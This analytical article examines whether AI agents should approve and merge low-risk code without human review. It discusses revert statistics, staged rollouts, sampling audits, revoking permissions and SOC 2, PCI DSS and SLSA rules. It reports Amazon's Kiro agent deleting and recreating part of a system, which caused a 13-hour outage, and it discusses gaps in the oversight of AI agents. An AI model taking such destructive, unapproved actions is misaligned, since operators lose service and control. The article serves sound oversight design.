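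Intercom's engineers add that people had approved every product change that caused an outage in the past. That had to be true, because every change then needed a person's approval. It shows that reviewers miss some faults, but not how many they catch.

Stark doesn't report how many changes at Ona were reverted or caused incidents, so his figures can't show whether automatic approval was safe. The median time from opening a pull request to its first approval fell from 2 hours 49 minutes to 3.8 minutes. Ona had also stopped assigning reviewers automatically and made authors choose their own, which could have shortened the wait for changes that still needed human review. Deployments per week tripled, but Stark calculated them by dividing the number of merged pull requests by four, so they aren't separate evidence that merges rose.

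Ona merged 3.15 times as many changes in the second period as in the first. If each change was as likely to fail as before, the number of failures also roughly tripled. Engineers had begun to write smaller changes, which should make each one less risky, but without a count of failures nobody can tell whether the lower risk per change outweighed the larger number of changes.

Customer.io's count of zero incidents in 500 changes has an upper limit of 0.76%, more than four times Meta's average rate in 2023.

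### What reverts leave out

A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault, traces it to a change and decides to undo it. Skipping review may affect each step. An engineer who has reviewed a change may recognise it as the cause when something breaks a week later, so a fault in a change that nobody read may take longer to trace. Unreviewed changes could then have fewer reverts without having fewer faults. Engineers may also fix a fault with another change instead of reverting the original, which is easy when an agent can write the correction in minutes.

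The share of changes that end in a revert can fall while the number of reverts rises. At He and colleagues' company, heavy use of AI was associated with 1.8 times as many pull requests per developer as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, so the share reverted fell by about a fifth.

He and colleagues also looked for bug fixes soon after a merge. Within seven days of an AI-labelled change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests that these developers were busier overall. The small remaining difference could easily be due to chance. This check can detect faults that engineers fix without reverting the original change, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether a fix touched the same files as that change.

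Some damage produces neither a revert nor a quick fix:

- **Unnoticed defects.** A report may leave out the last day of each month for a year before anyone compares it with the accounts.
- **Security holes.** The personal data in Customer.io's example would have gone to an outside service while the program worked normally and its tests passed.
- **Duplicated code.** An agent may write a third function for formatting dates because it hasn't found the other two. All three work until somebody corrects a fault in only one of them.
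- **Lost knowledge.** Engineers who haven't read the code take longer to repair it, and the delay appears in no count of faulty changes.

Review also spreads responsibility across a team. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) cites Alami and colleagues' finding that AI review tools weaken the sense of collective accountability, partly because a tool can't reciprocate a careful review.

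The independent evidence on reverts, like Intercom's, compares changes by who wrote them. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests from public GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025 and followed the merged ones for 90 days. The revert rate was 6.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 14.5% for the agent Devin and 11.5% for people. Three other agents, including Claude Code, did not differ clearly from people. Revert rates can therefore differ more between two agents than between agents and people on average, so a team can't assume that another company's rate would apply to its own agent.

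Codex had the lowest revert rate, and only 5.4% of its pull requests had a recorded review. Developers choose which agent to use and for what, and Kraishan warns that differences in the tasks may explain part of the result, so it does not show that review is unnecessary. His method also searched later changes to the same file for messages that mention a revert, and some of those changes may have undone somebody else's work. That may be one reason his rates are so far above Vercel's usual 1.7%.

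### Incidents linked to AI-written code

No public report up to December 2026 appears to trace a specific outage to an AI-written change that merged automatically under a low-risk rule. Meta's rate of 1/50 is above zero, so there must have been some incidents, but Adams and colleagues describe none. Companies rarely explain a failure in enough detail to show whether anyone had read the change.

The closest documented case is at Amazon. Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, relays a Financial Times report about Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let Kiro resolve a problem, and it deleted and recreated part of the system, causing a 13-hour disruption. Staff described an earlier outage involving another AI tool. In both cases, the engineers did not ask a second person to approve the changes, though they normally would.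 Amazon blames user error and says that the engineer in the December case had wider permissions than usual. The missing approval makes these cases relevant, but the account does not suggest that a merge rule had classed the changes as low-risk.

After a later series of outages, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level staff, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. An internal briefing had linked a trend of incidents to such changes. Amazon disputes this link, and its spokesperson told IT Brew that only one of the outages was related to AI and that none involved AI-generated code (*What to do about troubles with AI-generated code*, 2026).

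*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a much higher figure from a survey on a much broader question. In that survey, 81% of 300 engineering leaders reported an incident linked to AI coding tools within six months. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging software, and it didn't separate reviewed changes from unreviewed ones.

*'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports on outages at American banks and the National Security Agency in November 2026. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner linked them to badly applied security patches. AI tools had been finding vulnerabilities faster than staff could safely fix them. Nobody has traced the outages to automatic merges, and people appear to have approved at least some of the patches under heavy time pressure. Requiring approval does little good when the approver has no time to check what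 else a change might break.

### A trial that would measure the effect of review

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for long-term studies that connect what happened during the review of AI-written changes with later defects and maintenance. A company could go further and assign review at random:

1. The merge rule assesses every change as usual, and only the changes it would merge automatically enter the trial.
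2. Software assigns each of these changes at random, once the author has finished it. Half need a human review before they merge, and the other half merge immediately.
3. The team follows all of them for perhaps six months. It records incidents, reverts, security problems and later bug fixes to the same lines. The people who decide what caused a problem don't know which group the change was in.
4. The team compares the two groups as the software assigned them, even if somebody chose to review a change that didn't need it.

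Every change in the trial has passed the same rule, and people review a randomly chosen half, so neither Meta's selection nor the choices of Vercel's engineers could explain a difference between the reviewed and unreviewed changes. The reviewed half would also show how many real faults reviewers find in changes that would otherwise have merged. Such faults are probably more common than reverts, so the team would learn something useful early.

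If 0.39% of reviewed changes end in a revert, the full comparison needs about 6,000 changes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Vercel's repository would take about eight months to produce that many low-risk changes. Incidents are much rarer. Meta's figures imply a rate of about 1 in 30,000, and detecting a doubling of that would take nearly 700,000 diffs in each group. RADAR has reviewed as many as 25,000 diffs in a day, so at that peak rate Meta could fill both groups in about eight weeks. Most companies could never produce that many and would have to rely on more frequent outcomes.

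Assigning individual changes at random would miss some effects of the policy. Authors may write less carefully once they know nobody has to read their low-risk work, and reviewers may do better work on high-risk changes when they have fewer low-risk ones to read. At Vercel, the average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over five, and large high-risk changes waited 9 hours for a first review instead of 24.7. To measure these effects, a company would have to assign whole teams to one policy or the other for several months.

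## Checking, withdrawing and answering for automatic merges

Revert rates differ so much between agents that a team has to collect its own evidence before it allows automatic merges and for as long as they continue.

### Granting permission in stages

Vercel's engineers introduced their system in three phases. In the first, the classifier labelled every pull request, but the label was only an informational check on GitHub. The engineers compared the labels with their own assessments of risk. In the second phase, the agent posted each rating and its reasons as a comment, so authors could dispute them. In the third, LOW ratings started to lead to approval, while HIGH ratings produced a warning and still required a human reviewer.

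Before the test, the engineers also chose three conditions that would end it: a revert rate above 5.1%, more than 7.2 rollbacks a week, or a negative mood in the team. Choosing them early was sensible, because people used to fast merges may find excuses for a bad week. But the revert limit was loose. If it applied only to the 671 changes that skipped review, it would have allowed 34 reverts. At the rate for reviewed low-risk changes, about 2.6 reverts would be expected, and the chance of seven or more was under 2%. Stopping at the seventh revert would therefore have given a much earlier warning with little risk of a false alarm. The team's mood is also a poor safety measure, since engineers may be pleased to have less to review even if more faults get through.

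North reports that Rewind's engineers first simulated the AI reviewer on about 3,000 past pull requests. It then spent a week posting verdicts on pull requests in more than 400 repositories without affecting any merge. To go live, it had to agree with human reviewers at least 90% of the time. When a person also reviewed a change it had approved, the two agreed about 99% of the time.

A system can agree with human reviewers in nearly every case of a silent trial and still be bad at catching harmful changes, because people approve nearly all low-risk changes. Vercel's reviewers requested revisions to only 1% or 2% of theirs, so a program that approved every change without reading it would have agreed with them at least 98% of the time. A silent trial is more informative if the team also gives the system past changes known to have caused failures and counts how many it would have approved.

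### PagerDuty's fifty groups

PagerDuty, whose software alerts engineers when a service fails, plans to grant permission for one type of work at a time. *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) describes how the company's engineers identified ten types of work by analysing a few thousand pull requests from the previous six months. Documentation, configuration changes and dependency updates are among the lowest-risk types, and new features and changes to database structure are among the highest.

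Each change also gets an impact tier from one to five, with five the mildest, based on how far its effects reach and how easily the team could undo it. For example, correcting a typo in one manual and rewriting the emergency instructions for several services are both documentation changes, but they would belong to different tiers. Combining the ten types with the five tiers gives fifty groups.

A language model classifies each piece of work twice. It first reads the ticket and the agent's plan, so that risky work can get extra oversight before the agent writes any code. It then reads the finished change and confirms or corrects the first classification. People also label some of the changes so the engineers can measure the classifier's accuracy.

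A group becomes eligible for automatic approval if the engineers have seen enough examples and the share of the agent's pull requests that people approve without asking for revisions stays above the group's threshold. Work that no policy covers still goes to a person. The engineers also estimate how much working time each group takes up, since automating a rare task saves little time. More than half of the pull requests took less than an hour of active coding.

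PagerDuty doesn't publish its thresholds. For example, a team that wants to be 95% confident that people would approve more than 95% of a group's changes without revisions needs 59 such approvals in a row. Fifty groups would need 2,950 changes even if the changes were spread evenly, and some groups will rarely contain any. The engineers can get more examples for each rule by applying it to several groups, but good records in some groups could then hide a poor record in another.

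In July 2026, this PagerDuty system was "not yet making merge decisions". It classified real work and collected evidence while people still approved everything. PagerDuty doesn't appear to have announced automatic merging since then. Its later news, such as the launch reported in ITPro's *‘This is a massive change’*, is about Paige, an agent that helps engineers respond to incidents.

### When the evidence stops arriving

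Once a group of changes merges automatically, people no longer approve or reject them, so the approval rate that justified the permission stops updating. If the agent later gets worse at dependency updates, for example, the recorded rate will still be high.

The earlier approvals may also have been careless, and PagerDuty's engineers acknowledge that their measure can't detect this. If overworked reviewers approve every change in one group, that group will be among the first to meet a threshold based on approvals. Review time might help identify careless approvals, but a reviewer can leave a page open without reading it.

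Early users may also distort the figures, because they tend to believe in the system and forgive its mistakes. The engineers suggest occasionally returning a group to full human review to see whether its record holds up. They also plan to use reverts, later corrections, failed deployments and incidents as evidence. All of these depend on somebody noticing a problem, so a team still needs people to read some of the changes that merged with no reported problems.

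### Reading every merge or a sample

People at Mirage do a weekly review of every AI-approved merge. Changes don't have to wait for this review before merging, but someone still has to read them. Vercel merges about 230 changes a week without a human reviewer, and reading each for five minutes would take about 19 hours. At the same pace, a team with 20 such merges a week could finish in under two hours.

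A weekly review finds faults only after they have merged. At Intercom, code reaches production 12 minutes after merging on average, so a faulty change there could affect customers for almost a week before a reviewer saw it. Reviewers are also more likely to miss faults when they read a large batch at one sitting. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), which applies to companies that handle card payments, code review is tiring and works best on small amounts of code at a time.

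PagerDuty's engineers instead plan to have people review a sample of automatically merged changes. Suppose a share *p* of all such changes is faulty. The probability that *n* randomly chosen changes contain no fault is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 0.99% of merges are faulty, a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance of containing no faults. A team whose reviewer finds no fault in such a sample can therefore be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, the limit is approximately 3/*n*, which gives 3% for 100 merges and 0.1% for 3,000. The Wilson interval gives a higher limit of 1.3% for 300 merges because it is two-sided.

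The time needed depends on how many changes merge automatically and what share of them people read:

| Automatic merges per week | Weeks to read 300 if people read all | If they read 1 in 4 | If they read 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (a small team) | 15 | 60 | 150 |
| 230 (about Vercel's volume) | 1.3 | 5.2 | 13 |
| 520 (half of all merges at Ona) | 0.6 | 2.3 | 5.8 |

A small team that samples one in ten automatic merges would need almost three years to review 300. By then it would probably have replaced its model several times, and reviews of an old model's work are weak evidence about a new one. Such a team should read every automatic merge, at least at first. It would then reach 300 in about four months and would know about most faults within days.

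If a reviewer finds no faults in a sample of 300 merges, the fault rate could still be as high as about 1%, which at Vercel's volume would mean about 120 faulty merges a year. If the reviewer finds one fault, the upper limit on the fault rate rises to about 1.6%. The team should decide beforehand whether one fault is enough to suspend permission for automatic merges, and whether a misspelt label counts the same as a security hole.

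The calculation assumes that the reader notices every fault. If readers catch only half, a clean sample of 300 puts the total fault rate below about 2%. A team can measure the share of faults that readers catch by adding a few changes with planted faults to the reading list, without merging them, and counting how many the readers find. Software should choose the sample at random, since people tend to pick changes that look interesting or easy.

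Sampling before the merge would solve PagerDuty's problem more directly. The merge rule could send a random 1 in 20 eligible changes to an ordinary reviewer without marking them as a sample. Reviewers would then keep supplying human approvals, and the faults they found would never reach the main codebase. Authors would also have a reason to stay careful, because they wouldn't know which changes a colleague would read.

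### Taking permission back

A team can withdraw permission quickly if it keeps that permission in a policy outside the agent, as PagerDuty's engineers recommend. An invented policy might look like this:

```
documentation, tier 5         merge automatically
dependency update, tier 5     merge automatically
everything else               human review
```

Deleting the second line sends every later dependency update to a person, while the agent keeps writing updates as before. If the permission were in the agent's instructions, the team would have to find and edit every copy of them, and would still depend on the model following them.

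Changing the policy may not stop pull requests that the software has already approved from merging. On GitHub, those approvals can still satisfy branch protection, so the team also has to dismiss them and remove the affected pull requests from the merge queue. The team should practise this once before an incident.

Companies differ on whether software should withdraw permission for automatic merges by itself. PagerDuty's engineers want bad results to inform the policy without changing it automatically. Engineering leaders would decide, and might withdraw permission before an important launch even if nothing had gone wrong. Vercel set its stopping conditions in advance, and North writes that Rewind's rollout stops if the data no longer meet its criteria. It seems safest to let software suspend permission and require a person to restore it. A mistaken suspension means some extra reviews, but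 hundreds more changes could merge while people wait for a meeting.

Permission can also expire. When Rewind's engineers tell their AI reviewer to stop reporting a kind of finding, the instruction lapses after 90 days unless someone justifies it again. Under the same rule for merge permissions, a group would return to human review unless someone renewed its permission with recent evidence, which would help with groups that everyone has forgotten.

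### Undoing a bad merge

Someone has to be available to undo a change quickly. Intercom expects the engineer who ships a change to watch it in production and be ready to roll it back, even if an AI reviewer approved it. At Vercel, automatic merging moved the busiest merge time from 2–4 p.m. to 6–10 p.m., and the share of merges at weekends rose by 6.3 percentage points, so more of its changes reached production when fewer colleagues were likely to be at work.

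PagerDuty's engineers are considering limiting automatic merges to a team's working hours and adding a pause so that someone can intervene. Meta already delays landing some diffs. Neither company has said how such a pause should work alongside the changes that people are merging and deploying at the same time, and PagerDuty lists this as an open question.

The policy also needs an owner with the authority to suspend it. The PCI Security Standards Council's *AI Principles* recommends that one person have ultimate responsibility for an AI system's actions, and that the system have its own credentials, which the owner can revoke without affecting anyone else. At Ona, the head of product design and engineering approves changes to the criteria. A deputy should also be able to suspend the policy, since a fault may appear while the owner is on holiday.

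Some harm remains after a revert. Suppose an agent changes a company's retention policy to keep backups for 30 days instead of 90, and a nightly job then deletes the older ones. Reverting the change restores the setting but not the backups. North cites changes to retention policies as irreversible in a way that new features aren't.

Similarly, if an agent commits a password, removing it from the repository doesn't remove it from backups or developers' machines. SLSA's *Source*, part of a framework for protecting software from tampering on its way from developers to users, gives the same warning about deleted content in general. The team has to replace the password and check whether anyone has used it. A revert also can't undo emails or payments that a faulty program has already sent.

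In the earlier formula, a quick revert lowers *H*, the harm a bad change does, but only if the harm stops when the code is reverted. A good approval record therefore isn't enough reason to automatically merge changes that can delete data, expose secrets or send money. PagerDuty's impact tiers depend partly on how easily a change can be undone, which would help keep such changes from being approved automatically if the classifier recognised them.

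### Who answers for the change

Many business customers ask a supplier for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor assesses the supplier's controls over its systems and data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the criteria for these assessments. Criterion CC8.1, as quoted in *SOC 2 Academy* (Kirkpatrick, 2019), requires that the company "authorizes, designs, develops or acquires, configures, documents, tests, approves, and implements changes to infrastructure ...".

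The criterion doesn't mention peer review or specify that a person must approve each change. AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) states that applying the criteria requires judgement, and it provides "points of focus" to help managers design their controls. AICPA later revised these points but left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). An auditor therefore has to decide whether a company's own procedure controls its changes properly and whether its staff follow it.

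Four companies have designed different procedures for low-risk changes:

| Company | Who approves the change | Who merges it |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | An AI agent | The agent |
| Intercom | An AI reviewer | The automated system, when the whole process is autonomous |
| Ona | An AI agent | A person |
| Rewind | An AI reviewer | A person if an agent wrote the change; otherwise an engineer or GitHub's automatic merge |

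Vercel's engineers argue that compliance frameworks require a consistent process for authorising, documenting, testing and approving changes, and that manual peer review is only one way to provide it. Vercel's head of governance, risk and compliance helped design the system. Every pull request now has a risk rating with reasons, even if nobody comments on it. This gives an auditor more to read, but wrong ratings come with reasons too, so the auditor would also need to see how often the ratings are right.

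Intercom records the comments, decision, test results and merge for each change, whether a person or an AI reviewer approves it. It consulted its auditor, Schellman, before expanding automatic approval, and reports that they worked together to confirm that the process and its evidence meet SOC 2 and several other standards. Intercom doesn't publish the auditor's assessment.

At Ona, a person always presses the merge button, and Stark describes that click as the approval event for SOC 2. The company stores the agent's review with the engineer's name and the time of the merge. Stark also says that authors now merge immediately because approval arrives while they are still thinking about the change, so the person who clicks is often the author of the change. The click establishes who is responsible and gives that person a last chance to stop the merge, but it doesn't mean that a second person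 has read the code.

Rewind's AI reviewer may approve changes that agents write, but a human engineer has to merge them and is then accountable for the result. North presents this rule as separation of duties, the principle that no single party should control a whole process. Rewind also links each incident to any AI approval involved. Every quarter, it compares reverts of AI-approved and human-approved changes, reads a sample of the AI reviewer's comments and keeps the results as evidence for auditors.

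Mirage's weekly review would give an auditor a record that a person read each change, although only after it had merged. A merge click can't show that. The record is also fairer than a click to the person who answers for a change, because an engineer who merges 30 agent-written changes in an afternoon can be held responsible for all of them without having had time to understand any.

### Payment card rules

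The card payment standard, PCI DSS, is more specific. Its software rules cover code that a company writes or commissions for systems that hold card data or connect to systems that do. Under Requirement 6.2.3, this code must be reviewed for security weaknesses before release, and a note allows the review to be manual, automated or both. On a plain reading, an AI review can count if it looks for the required weaknesses and the company corrects any it finds.

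Requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only to reviews done by people. The reviewer must know about secure coding and cannot be the author. A manager must also approve the change before release. "Manager" here means a person formally responsible for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code. A manual review therefore involves at least three people, while the requirement for automated reviews does not mention any.

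However, an automated review doesn't replace approval. Requirement 6.5.1 separately calls for documented approval by "authorized parties", and the PCI Security Standards Council's guidance refers to individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand a change's impact. Requirement 6.5.4 separates roles so that only reviewed and approved changes reach production. According to the guidance, one purpose is to ensure that hiding something would take two people conspiring. A single agent that writes, approves and deploys code would defeat that purpose.

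The PCI Security Standards Council's principles on AI, which are guidance and not requirements, advise against giving AI systems tasks that involve formally accepting responsibility, including management-level approvals. They also advise against automating the whole process of creating and deploying software without a person involved. An AI system may contribute to an approval decision and act once a person has made it.

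That approval need not be separate for each change. In an example from the PCI Security Standards Council, an AI system installs security patches, and a responsible person might approve each system individually or, after a risk analysis, give one blanket approval. A company could argue that its written merge rule is a blanket approval for low-risk changes. It is uncertain whether an assessor would accept this for new code, because a known patch is much easier to assess in advance than code an agent hasn't written yet. No title in the Council's *All FAQs*, which included updates up to August 2026, concerns AI code review.

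### Two-person review under SLSA

An AI reviewer doesn't count towards Level 4, the highest level of SLSA's rules for source code. At that level, two "trusted persons" must agree to every change to a protected branch, and the definition of a trusted person begins with "a human". A developer who submits an agent's code under her own name counts as one of the two, so she needs only one colleague's review. If the agent submits the code itself, two people have to review it. Revisions made after an approval also need review before the merge.

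A company that merges automatically can meet Level 3, which requires it to document its own technical controls, enforce them continuously and keep records showing which controls applied to each version. Those controls could include a merge rule with an AI reviewer. Users of the software would then know how its changes had entered the codebase, and the company would not be claiming that two people had read them.

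SLSA also allows a permanent exception for a "trusted robot", such as Dependabot or a program that copies code between repositories, which may merge changes that two people haven't reviewed. The company must define exactly where the robot may act and ensure that no one person can alter its identity or code.

A program that applies a fixed merge rule could meet those conditions if changes to the rule need a second person's approval. A general coding agent fits them less well because, although its own code may be protected, one developer can still decide what it writes by changing the prompt. Level 4 is meant to prevent one person from changing the software alone. That developer would have far less influence if the exception covered only updates of approved libraries to named versions, rather than everything the agent classifies as low-risk.
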